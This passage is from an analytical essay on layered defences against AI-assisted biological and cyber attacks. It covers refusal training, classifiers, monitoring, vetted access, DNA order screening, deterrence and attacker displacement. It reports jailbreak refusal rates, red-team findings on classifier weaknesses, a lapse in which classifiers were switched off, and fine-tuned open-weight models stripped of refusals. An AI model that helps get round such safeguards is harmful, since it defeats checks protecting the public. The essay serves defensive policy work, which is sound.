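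Honest users lose whatever the filter removes, and no provider can restore it for a hospital. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on school and college biology but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the filtered material. It is therefore unknown how much a virologist would lose. Their models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from what remains.

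### Refusal training

After the main training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline and requests it should answer. This makes the model less likely to help people who ask more or less openly for something harmful. Results vary widely between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of dangerous biology questions. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of them, and the most cautious refused almost all. Even the best open-weight model refused less than half.

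To test for cyber misuse, Anthropic gave its models 61 forbidden requests, ten times each, without the extra protections that surround its products. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time, slightly less often than the smaller, less capable Haiku 5.5, which refused 84.3%. The older Haiku 4.5 had refused only 66.6%. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted security requests, compared with 88.7% for its predecessor, so its higher refusal rate did not make it less useful to legitimate users.

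OpenAI ran a harder test made up of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. These are OpenAI's own results, and they count only refusals by the model, before any other layer of safeguards acts.

An average refusal rate doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally on every harmful request or consistently on some of them. If a model with an average of 81% refuses every harmful request 81% of the time, someone who asks five times has a 65% chance of getting help at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. If it instead always refuses 81% of the requests and never refuses the others, asking again makes no difference. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between. Anthropic ran each request ten times, so the share of requests that a model refused in all ten runs would be a better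 measure of how well it resists persistent attackers than the average is.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Because refusal training misses some attempts, developers add separate classifiers that check what passes between the user and the model. Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and one for answers. Its developers wrote a constitution, a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and used it to generate artificial training examples. They could adapt the system to a new threat by changing the rules. The answer classifier worked while the model was still writing, so it could stop an answer partway.

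Testers later found weaknesses that arose because each classifier checked only its own half of the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that assesses the answer together with the request. They also found that attackers who get past the old filters can still end up with a less helpful model. Under two such workarounds, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32%.

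Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen the traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The whole system needs 3.5% of the extra computing power that the first design needed.

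A second advantage of the probe is that it combines better with a separate classifier than another classifier does. On a collection of attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. This supports the advice to build layers that work from different kinds of input, even though the probe and the classifiers learned from the same kind of examples. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting using the same data on which they reported the result, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights did almost as well.

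They then paid testers to attack successive versions. In the table, a high-risk flaw is a method that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
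| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the final system is best is very weak, because its rate is based on one flaw. If flaws turn up at random, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the first design's rate. The rates count working methods rather than missed attacks, and a person who has found a method can reuse it until the developer notices.

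Nobody in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system, in about 1,700 hours of trying. Nobody in the programme found one against the previous, two-stage version either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the final system is therefore better evidence about moderately skilled attackers than about the best ones.

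Anthropic measured how often the final system would refuse users by running it in the background on a month of real traffic. It would have refused 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. The original paper had reported 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the first design, so on that comparison refusals fell by about a third. Almost all of the remaining refusals probably affect honest people. If one exchange in a million were harmful, the system would refuse 500 exchanges for every harmful one. These errors affect scientists disproportionately, and the probe, when used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

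One way to reduce this problem is to answer the user with a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 answers it instead. This is safe only if Opus 5 is much less capable in biology than Fable 5, as Anthropic says it is. But the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, interprets the published results as showing that Opus 5 is slightly better at virology than Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Opus 5 does have its own filters, however.

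Anthropic gives its leading model, Opus 5.5, broader biology filters than Sonnet 5.5, although it puts both models below CB-2. The broader filters also restrict research abilities that people could use for good as well as harm, so Anthropic accepts losing more beneficial uses.

A classifier also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in August 2026: its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The paid testers could not have found this gap, because they attacked classifiers that were running. In the terms of the example, contractors had an unfiltered version of H.

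### Monitoring accounts over time

A person can spread harmful work over several requests or several models so that each part looks harmless. If honest users also make each of these requests, a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't stop the misuse, however accurate it is. Detecting it requires examining the requests together.

Suppose one user in a million has harmful intentions, and these users are ten times as likely as others to make each of five kinds of request. One such request raises the odds that a user has harmful intentions from one in a million to one in 100,000, which is too low to justify refusing. If the requests are otherwise independent, the odds for a user who makes all five are one in ten, and a provider would want to look at that account. If the user instead sent three of the requests to one provider and two to another, the odds would be one in 1,000 at the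 first and one in 10,000 at the second, and probably neither would act.

This calculation is weak because it treats the five requests as independent. A scientist who works in the relevant field may well make all five in an ordinary week, so the combination is weaker evidence about her than the multiplication implies. Monitoring over time therefore falsely flags the people with the best reasons to make these requests.

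OpenAI combines refusals and classifiers with what it calls offline detection and threat disruption, which means looking for misuse outside the live conversation and acting against those responsible. For Astra, it improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations. It also gives its monitoring systems a wider view of accounts it considers high-risk. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from these users. This lets OpenAI be strict with a few people and more relaxed with everyone else, provided it flags the right accounts. Neither document gives a figure for how often it does so.

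Anthropic publishes reports on the misuse it finds. WDBO, an American news outlet, describes one from September 2026 that covers roughly the previous nine months. The cases involved spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and unnamed people who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Reports like this show that monitoring catches real attempts, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from them because the number of undetected attempts is unknown.

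A provider that closes an account removes H for that user, at least until he opens another. Telling someone else what it saw also removes U, which no filter can do by itself. But filters that drive careful attackers away from the hosted model could prevent the provider from seeing what they do, as in the earlier example with condition W.

Legitimate users lose some privacy, because a provider can only connect requests that it has kept. OpenAI also warns that its checks on Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long automated tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

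### Vetted access

Attackers and defenders often make the same requests. Someone who maintains a hospital's network wants to find its weaknesses before an intruder does, but a filter that blocks the intruder also blocks her. Vetted access is meant to tell the two apart by checking who they are.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a single set of weights offered with two levels of safeguards. The public gets the model as Fable 5, with additional safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Vetted partners in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software infrastructure, get it as Mythos 5. The two score similarly except where Fable 5's classifiers trigger, and there Fable 5 scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8.

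OpenAI has taken a similar approach with Astra. It is giving a small group of testers the model's advanced cyber capabilities first, and then plans to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI would not name. In biology, OpenAI limits access to a specialised research model to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

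Vetting could also offset the main drawback of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let trusted users connect the model to a database containing that knowledge. They found that filtered models can still use information they are given, a weakness that would become an advantage here. This approach works only for hosted models, where the provider controls the connection.

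These programmes put people outside them at a disadvantage. A small company's only security engineer has the same need as a large bank's team but is less likely to be among the first testers. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards will at first cause more friction than it eventually intends. Developers can relax the limits as they learn more. Anthropic, for instance, designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but allow some searches for vulnerabilities.

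In the example, vetting denies the strongest form of H to everyone except approved users. An approved user who already has E and L gains no new route to harm, because {E, L} was a complete pathway without a model. The concern is an approved user who has a legitimate laboratory but not quite enough expertise. The example contains no pathway for such a person, but a developer who gives approved users an unrestricted model should check whether {H, L} has become one. No filter would block that pathway, and good credentials would help complete it.

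Developers can't easily measure how often vetting approves people who mean harm, because such a user looks like any other until they act. They therefore have reason to keep monitoring users after approving them.

### Protecting the weights

All the hosted safeguards depend on the weights staying with the provider. A thief who copies them effectively has an open-weight model that nobody else has, with the abilities of a leading hosted model and none of its filters or monitoring. Protecting the weights prevents a hosted capability from becoming a new, stronger form of O, though it doesn't block a pathway that is open today.

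The protection matters most against those capable of stealing the weights, such as state intelligence services, organised criminals and employees. OpenAI mentions stricter isolation of its internal systems and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Encryption protects a stored file, but the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it also has to isolate the machines that run it. OpenAI's overview doesn't estimate how well these measures would work. A reliable estimate seems very hard to produce, because serious attempts are rare and a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

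Anthropic assesses its security controls and deployment safeguards together in its regular risk reports. That makes sense because a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests does nothing to stop someone who has stolen the model. Security controls hardly affect ordinary users, but they inconvenience the developer's staff and outside researchers who would learn more from the weights than from a chat window.

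### What remains after the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these layers, since classifiers and account monitoring run on the provider's computers. The developer can publish a classifier with the model but can't make anyone use it. The effects of refusal training are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but a little further training can undo them.

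| Safeguard | Where it operates | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | In what the model has learned | Remains, unless someone retrains the model or supplies the missing information |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Present at first, but cheap to remove |
| Classifiers | On the provider's computers | Optional for the user |
| Account monitoring | In the provider's records | Gone |
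| Vetted access | At the provider's login | Gone, since anyone can download the model |
| Weight protection | In the developer's storage | No longer has a purpose |

Some people alter open-weight models to stop them refusing requests, then share the altered models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study of how models respond to terrorist misuse. Ordinary models did poorly, and altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. An attacker therefore may not need to alter a model himself, because he can download one that is already altered.

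Few developers of open-weight models test for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), argues that existing evaluations suit hosted models and miss risks specific to open weights. The study proposes evaluation methods for those risks and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the standards checked, and most met none. A high refusal rate published with an open-weight model therefore usually describes the model as released, and an attacker may use a modified version.

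Data filtering is the exception, and the invented probabilities show how it could work alongside safeguards on hosted models. If filters and monitoring stop 90% of hosted help, the probability of H falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the risk of harm falls by 34%. If data filtering instead halves the probability of O, from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk falls by only 12%. Together the two measures lower it by 57%, more than the sum of their separate effects, because safeguards on H and O are complements.

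That second assumption is optimistic. Data filtering can only protect models that haven't been trained yet, and O holds as long as one sufficiently capable unfiltered model is available for download.

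## Safeguards on materials, detection and response

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but a supplier can still refuse to ship them a restricted material. In the six-condition example, both pathways that involve a model require obtaining the material (M) and going unnoticed (U). A supplier can check buyers without knowing whether a model helped them, or which one.

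A safeguard on M also covers sources of help that the defender forgot. Suppose some attackers can get advice from a human specialist (S), which adds the pathway {S, M, U}. {H, O, L} is no longer a blocking set, because the new pathway includes none of the three, but {M, L} still blocks every pathway. If the chance of finding a specialist is 10% and the other invented probabilities stay the same, removing both kinds of model lowers the risk by 76%, while removing M alone lowers it by 88%.

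A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues similarly about real biology in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, saying that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks but their users still depend on the biology supply chain to make anything. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends safeguards at several steps partly because they work against threats with and without AI.

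### RAND's layered strategy

In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy against biological attack that combines safeguards inside and outside AI companies. The lead author, Steph Guerra, is a molecular biologist who runs RAND's research on AI and biology. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the strategy covers only events at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, and deals mostly with preventing a release rather than coping with one.

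Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the method used in the report of the same name. Guerra's team assessed what different types of actor could do at each step towards an attack, from the first idea to a finished weapon, then examined where each safeguard would hinder them. ScholarPeer counts six types of actor, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's.

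Another way to find pathways is to map actors against steps. An actor has to complete every step, so the steps are joined by AND. Different actors complete them by different means, so those alternatives are joined by OR. The method also shows which conditions an actor already has. A state with its own scientists and laboratories has E and L from the start, so its pathway is complete before it asks a model anything.

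Three of the strategy's nine mitigations limit access to information and AI tools, one expands the screening of products and customers, three aim to deter attacks, and two detect misuse. The table relates them to the example. RAND doesn't use these letters, and the last two columns extend RAND's broad distinction between lone actors and states.

| Mitigation | What it acts on | Whom it might stop | Whom it probably wouldn't |
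|---|---|---|---|
| Three limits on information and AI tools, including safeguards for open-weight models and managed access | H and O | People who lack expertise | States and groups with their own experts |
| Screening of products and customers | M | People who have to buy what they need | Staff of approved laboratories, and states that can make their own materials |
| Early warning | Intent, and the spread of an outbreak | Actors who rely on surprise | Actors who expect to succeed anyway |
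| Attribution | Intent | States and others who fear retaliation | People who don't mind being identified |
| Rapid outbreak response | Intent, and the spread of an outbreak | Actors who want harm on a very large scale | Actors content with less |
| Real-time monitoring of AI use | U | Users of hosted models | Users of open-weight models |
| Sharing of warning signs | U | People who deal with several companies | Programmes that are self-sufficient |

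RAND's three limits on access include managed access and model safeguards, covered in the previous section, and protection for some biological software and data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the greater concern is open tools and data, including those from universities. She proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most easily misused. Similar controls on human genome data already protect privacy without stopping research. Still, a scientist who has to apply for data that used to be openly available loses time, and may never start a project that needed only a quick look at the data.

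### Intent as a condition

The example left out the attacker's intent because it would appear in every pathway. That made sense for comparing safeguards on models and materials, but intent may be the only condition a defender can still remove. If I stands for intent, the state's pathway is {I, E, L}. When the defender can't take away the state's scientists or laboratories, intent is the only condition left to remove.

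In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but won't slow a sophisticated state programme by themselves, whereas early detection and attribution might slow one. ScholarPeer reports that RAND considers ideologically driven non-state groups, by contrast, fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

The harder case is a well-funded group that doesn't fear punishment. RAND suggests that well-funded groups may respond better to deterrence than to restrictions, but that depends on what the group wants. If a group can get round the restrictions and doesn't care about the consequences, the defender has to find it before it acts. I think this is the best argument for putting detection at the centre of the strategy, as RAND does.

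It is hard to know how well the nine mitigations would work together. Guerra acknowledges that researchers can't easily test the risk from end to end, so they rely on snapshots of what AI contributes at particular points. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) gave further reasons for caution, including uncertain biological data and the role of unwritten laboratory skill. They still agreed that layers spanning AI models and the biological supply chain are valuable. Their agreement is useful for choosing where to start, but it doesn't show how often the layers would miss a threat.

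Timing is a more immediate problem. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's hardest mitigations would take more than four years to build. If open-weight models remain less than a year behind hosted models, they will match today's hosted models well before those mitigations are ready.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies make DNA to order for researchers, who use it in work such as developing medicines. Before filling an order, a company that screens compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern. It also checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the product. Both checks act on M.

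AI can affect M as well as H. In a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra distinguishes between AI that helps a person overcome technical obstacles, AI that helps them get around biosecurity controls, and AI that designs something not found in nature. The third is a problem for a check that relies on a list of known threats.

Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) found that screening software did not reliably detect some sequences designed with AI, and then updated the software to fix this. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy doubted the update would be enough. He and his colleagues think it is still unclear whether AI will make it easier to design a new harmful function or to detect one.

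The study is evidence that defenders can repair a screening tool after finding a weakness, which nobody can do with a published model. It also shows that a tool's miss rate can change even if the tool doesn't. A supplier needs to keep testing its software against new designs, because a good result from two years ago is a poor guide to how well the software screens orders today.

Checking the customer can stop harmful orders that sequence screening misses, because it doesn't depend on recognising the sequence. If each check misses 20% of harmful orders and the misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If a new kind of design always gets past sequence screening, the customer check would still stop 80% of those orders. But this requires the supplier to examine every customer properly. If staff look closely at a customer only after the screening software raises an alarm, any order the software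 misses gets past both checks.

Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose a third source of evidence. A supplier can't tell from a sequence alone what its designer was trying to achieve, so they want design software to keep a signed record of how each sequence was designed, in a form that exposes later tampering. Suppliers could then ask for the record with the order. They consider the technology mature. The harder problems are that nobody yet governs the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have the staff to review the records. A missing record would also give little reason for suspicion until most honest customers could supply one.

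### Who would have to screen

The main US proposal for compulsory screening in 2026 was the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write the regulations. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 29 January with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

According to BillTrack50, which summarises legislation, the duties would cover companies that make and sell synthetic DNA or RNA, and companies that produce or distribute the machines for making it. The machines matter because a laboratory that makes its own DNA places no order for others to check. Companies would have to screen for sequences of concern and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy.

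They would also have to submit to audits and could face fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. Another PolicyRisk summary says that inspectors could run unannounced tests that imitate an attacker, and that a company that failed to comply could lose its certification. These tests could also produce the miss rates that a defender needs.

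These duties were still proposals in July 2026, when PolicyRisk listed the bill as introduced, the first stage of the process. A month earlier, scientists, technologists and former White House officials had signed a letter supporting compulsory screening and record-keeping. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026) describes support ranging from the heads of leading AI companies to AI sceptics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also endorsed the bill.

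Compulsory screening would make the most difference at suppliers that don't screen. Even if nine suppliers in ten have excellent checks, a buyer who knows that the tenth has none can avoid being checked. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, notes that the bill would apply to every supplier selling to American customers. It would not cover a foreign supplier with only foreign customers. RAND warns that several of its mitigations become less effective if the United States acts alone.

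Defenders could also protect materials and tools other than DNA. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology*, a 2026 article on which measures to put first, includes better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. This may be quicker than writing new rules because the legal authority already exists.

### Pooling weak signals

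A refused order protects the public only if the person can't try again. Suppose a supplier turns away 90% of harmful orders, and someone tries ten suppliers whose decisions are independent. The chance that at least one order succeeds is 65%. If every refusal instead led to an investigation that ended the attempt, the chance would be 10%, because only the first order would count. If one refusal in five did so, it would be 34%. (As with a model's refusals, trying again gains less if every supplier uses the same software and rules.)

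RAND wants to extend this sharing to signals much weaker than a refusal. One example was the user who split five requests between two AI providers. An attacker could also spread purchases over several suppliers.

Pooling flags across companies could greatly reduce the number of people to investigate. In a hypothetical case, a million people deal with an AI provider, a DNA supplier and an equipment vendor. Each company's system flags 1% of them, or 10,000 people, which is far too many to investigate. If the three systems' flags were independent, only about one honest person would be on all three lists. Someone with a harmful plan whom each system had an 80% chance of flagging would have a 51% chance of being on all three.

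Honest people's flags aren't independent, though. Suppose 1,000 of the million are scientists in a relevant field, and each system flags half of them at random while still flagging 1% of customers overall. About 126 honest people would then be on all three lists, and 125 of them would be those scientists. People could review a list that short, but nearly everyone on it would have a good explanation.

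The rule would also miss anyone who used an open-weight model, because the AI provider would have no record to flag. Investigating everyone who appears on at least two lists would avoid that gap, but it would raise the number of honest people investigated to about 770. A defender therefore has to choose how many honest scientists to investigate to find a rare attacker. Better data can reduce that number, but the defender would still have to make this tradeoff.

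The privacy objection concerns everyone in the database, including people who never come under investigation. Their questions to a chatbot may be personal, and a company's DNA orders may reveal a product it hasn't announced. Combining these records makes a leak more damaging. A government could also use them for purposes other than preventing attacks, unless the law forbids it.

Companies need to know what they may share, with whom, and what happens if a warning is wrong. RAND lists legal clarification among the investments its strategy requires. A scientist who loses access because of a shared warning would need a way to see and contest the allegation, particularly if every supplier acts on the same warning.

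Suppliers can do some of this comparison without a central list of names. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would require them to support privacy-preserving ways of detecting when a customer splits a purchase between them. Suppliers could use encryption to compare records and learn only that a match exists, then seek permission to see more. This would expose less about honest customers. Someone still has to decide what counts as a match and investigate it, so the governance and staffing problems that Berke and colleagues describe remain.

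### Deterrence

Deterrence works on an attacker's expectations. In a simple model, an attacker goes ahead if

P(success) × value of success − cost − P(identified) × punishment > 0

Suppose an attacker values success at 100 and would lose 10 by mounting the attack and another 200 if punished. The attacker has a 50% chance of success and expects a 10% chance of being identified. The attack's expected value is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, so it looks worthwhile. If better attribution raises the chance of identification to 30%, the expected value falls to −20. If a rapid response instead halves what success would achieve, it falls to −5.

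The probabilities in the formula are the attacker's own estimates, so a government that can trace an attack but keeps this ability secret gains evidence afterwards without deterring anyone. The model also shows why some actors are hard to deter. If the attacker gives no weight to punishment, the original result is 40, and better attribution doesn't change it. The response that halves the value of success still lowers the result, but only to 15.

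Attribution is especially important for biological attacks because the attacker can hope that nobody will recognise the attack. According to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026), attackers are expected to act covertly, which makes timely detection and attribution central to defence. The summary also reports that the technologies for a strong defence are largely available, but governments haven't yet combined them into a layered system.

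If a government wrongly attributes an outbreak to another state, it could retaliate against a country that did nothing. Mistakes in other safeguards don't carry this risk. When a supplier refuses an honest customer, for example, the customer loses an order. Evidence for attribution has to come soon enough to influence events and be good enough to justify the response, and those aims can conflict while an outbreak is still spreading.

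### Response and resilience

RAND counts a rapid outbreak response as deterrence because an attacker gains less from an outbreak that doctors soon contain. It also saves lives when deterrence fails. It begins after the pathway is complete, so it can protect people from the expert in {E, L}, whom neither a model's filter nor a supplier would have stopped.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give this later stage a place of its own. They divide defences into prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting, response, which keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from ending humanity. The probability of extinction is the product of three factors:

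P(catastrophe starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it ends humanity, if it becomes global)

Halving any factor halves the product. The same structure works for less extreme harms if the last factor is, for example, the chance that hospitals and food supplies break down during a pandemic. This structure corrects a limitation of the six-condition example, in which the harm either happens or doesn't and the defender can do nothing once a pathway is complete.

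Suppose the harm in the example is the release of something that could cause a pandemic, and the chance of a release is the original 7.9%. A response that contains nine outbreaks in ten lowers the chance of a pandemic to 0.79%. Removing M as well lowers the chance of a release to 1%, all of it through {E, L}. The chance of a pandemic then falls to 0.1%, which neither measure would achieve alone.

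This calculation assumes that the response works equally well against every release, but it may not. An attacker who gets past strong prevention is probably more capable than one who doesn't, and might cause an outbreak that is harder to contain. Public health agencies have learned mostly from natural outbreaks, in which no one was trying to defeat the response, so their past success could overstate how well they would do against an attack.

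Preparing for natural outbreaks still provides much of what a defender needs. The bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence against AI-related biological risk. CSET considers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Deterrence can't prevent accidents, because nobody intends them, but the same diagnostics and treatments help in both cases. A government can therefore justify spending on response even if it doubts that AI will make attacks more likely.

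The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends using AI to improve disease surveillance, diagnostics, treatments and attribution. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) base a wider strategy for discouraging attacks on the ability to withstand them. These proposals depend on capacity that exists before an emergency. Designing a treatment faster helps less if factories can't make enough of it, or if nobody has agreed who receives it first.

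### Patches and early access in cybersecurity

Repairing vulnerable software is the closest equivalent in cybersecurity to controlling a material, because an intruder who plans to use a particular flaw needs a system that still has it. Once the owner installs an effective patch, no intruder can use that flaw against the system, whether they found it with a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI.

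Restricted early access gives selected defenders time to fix flaws before potential attackers have a comparable model. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws.

The delay helps only if people install the patches. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched each month, one in eight is still exposed after three months. Owners who wait to patch until the model is public get almost no benefit from the early access.

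Attackers keep some advantage even when defenders can patch flaws. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* points out that defenders have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one they overlooked. It also reports that Aveggio and colleagues at RAND found that biology favours attackers too. But software companies can send a fix to millions of machines within days. A vaccine is the closest biological equivalent, and it takes much longer to develop, manufacture and give to everyone who needs it.

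## Attackers who switch to another pathway

The risk calculations so far have mostly treated each condition as a matter of chance, so blocking one pathway left the others as likely as before. But people who want to cause harm choose the route that suits them best, and when a safeguard blocks it, they can switch to another pathway, target or tool, which criminologists call displacement.

### One attempt at the best route

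In the six-condition example, the hosted-model pathway {H, M, U} succeeds with probability 0.05, the open-weight pathway {O, M, U} with probability 0.04, and the expert's pathway {E, L} with probability 0.01. If an attacker can make only one attempt and must choose a pathway before learning which conditions hold, he picks the hosted-model pathway because it is the most likely to succeed, and the risk is 0.05. The earlier figure of 0.0793 is the probability that at least one pathway is open, which assumes he can try all three.

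| Conditions removed | Best route left | Risk | Reduction | Reduction under chance events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {H, M, U} | 0.05 | | |
| H | {O, M, U} | 0.04 | 20% | 37% |
| O | {H, M, U} | 0.05 | 0% | 25% |
| H and O | {E, L} | 0.01 | 80% | 87% |
| M | {E, L} | 0.01 | 80% | 87% |
| L | {H, M, U} | 0.05 | 0% | 12% |
| M and L | None | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Against this attacker, closing the best route reduces the risk only by the difference between that route and the next best. Other routes are not worth closing until they become the best one left. H and O are therefore even stronger complements than before, since removing H alone cuts the risk by 20%, removing O alone doesn't cut it at all, and removing both cuts it by 80%.

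Improving the filter also soon stops reducing the risk. A filter that stops a fifth of hosted help lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives both model pathways a 0.04 chance of success. A perfect filter would reduce the risk no further, because the attacker could switch to the open-weight model and have the same chance. Halving the chance of obtaining the material, by contrast, halves the risk, because both pathways need the material and the attacker can't avoid that safeguard by changing models.

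The calculation is crude because it ignores what attackers know about themselves. The 1% of people who have both expertise and a laboratory would take the third route immediately. If everyone else takes the best model pathway, the risk is 0.0595 and removing H cuts it by 17%, which is close to the crude result.

A bigger assumption is that everyone who loses the hosted model switches. If only a share s of them do, and the rest give up, removing H leaves a risk of 0.04 × s. This cuts the risk by 20% if everyone switches, 60% if half do and 100% if nobody does. The benefit of blocking hosted help therefore depends heavily on how people behave when a safeguard stops them.

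### Metal detectors and embassies

The best-known evidence that attackers switch comes from terrorism. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, the economist Walter Enders explains the theory he and Todd Sandler set out to test. Terrorist groups try to economise on scarce resources, much as firms do, so when one type of attack starts to require more resources, they should move to similar types. Economists now usually model this as a game in which the government chooses its defences and the terrorists then respond. In these models, a defensive measure either increases the resources an attack requires or makes the attack less likely to succeed, as *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains.

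*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) evaluated six policies using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It combined vector autoregression with intervention analysis. Vector autoregression estimates how the number of attacks of each type depends on the recent numbers of every type, so it can show one type replacing another. Intervention analysis tests whether those numbers shift when a policy begins.

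Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors in airports reduced skyjackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Like skyjackings, kidnappings and barricade missions produce hostages, as the theory would predict. The detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, although they weren't installed for that purpose. Enders and Sandler therefore reported both substitutes and complements among types of attack.

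The detectors were still useful despite displacement. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier studied four policies from 1973 to 1986 and judged the detectors the most successful. The other three were tighter security for US embassies and personnel, the Reagan administration's anti-terrorism laws, and the US strike on Libya.

Protecting buildings can make attacks more harmful as well as redirect them. A US National Science Foundation article on this research reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers who bypassed facilities and targeted people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. A defender who counts only incidents could therefore record an improvement while more people die.

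Several limits affect how far this evidence applies to AI misuse. A before-and-after study of this kind has no comparison group, so its estimates may include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The data cover only transnational attacks, so a group that switched to domestic ones would appear to have stopped attacking. The attackers were also organised groups, many of which presumably already knew several methods of attack, so a lone person with one plan might respond quite differently.

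### Crimes that don't move

Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning changes that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations that could have revealed it. The opposite, a fall in crimes that the measure did not target, appeared in 27%. When displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the gains, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a source of guidance for police.

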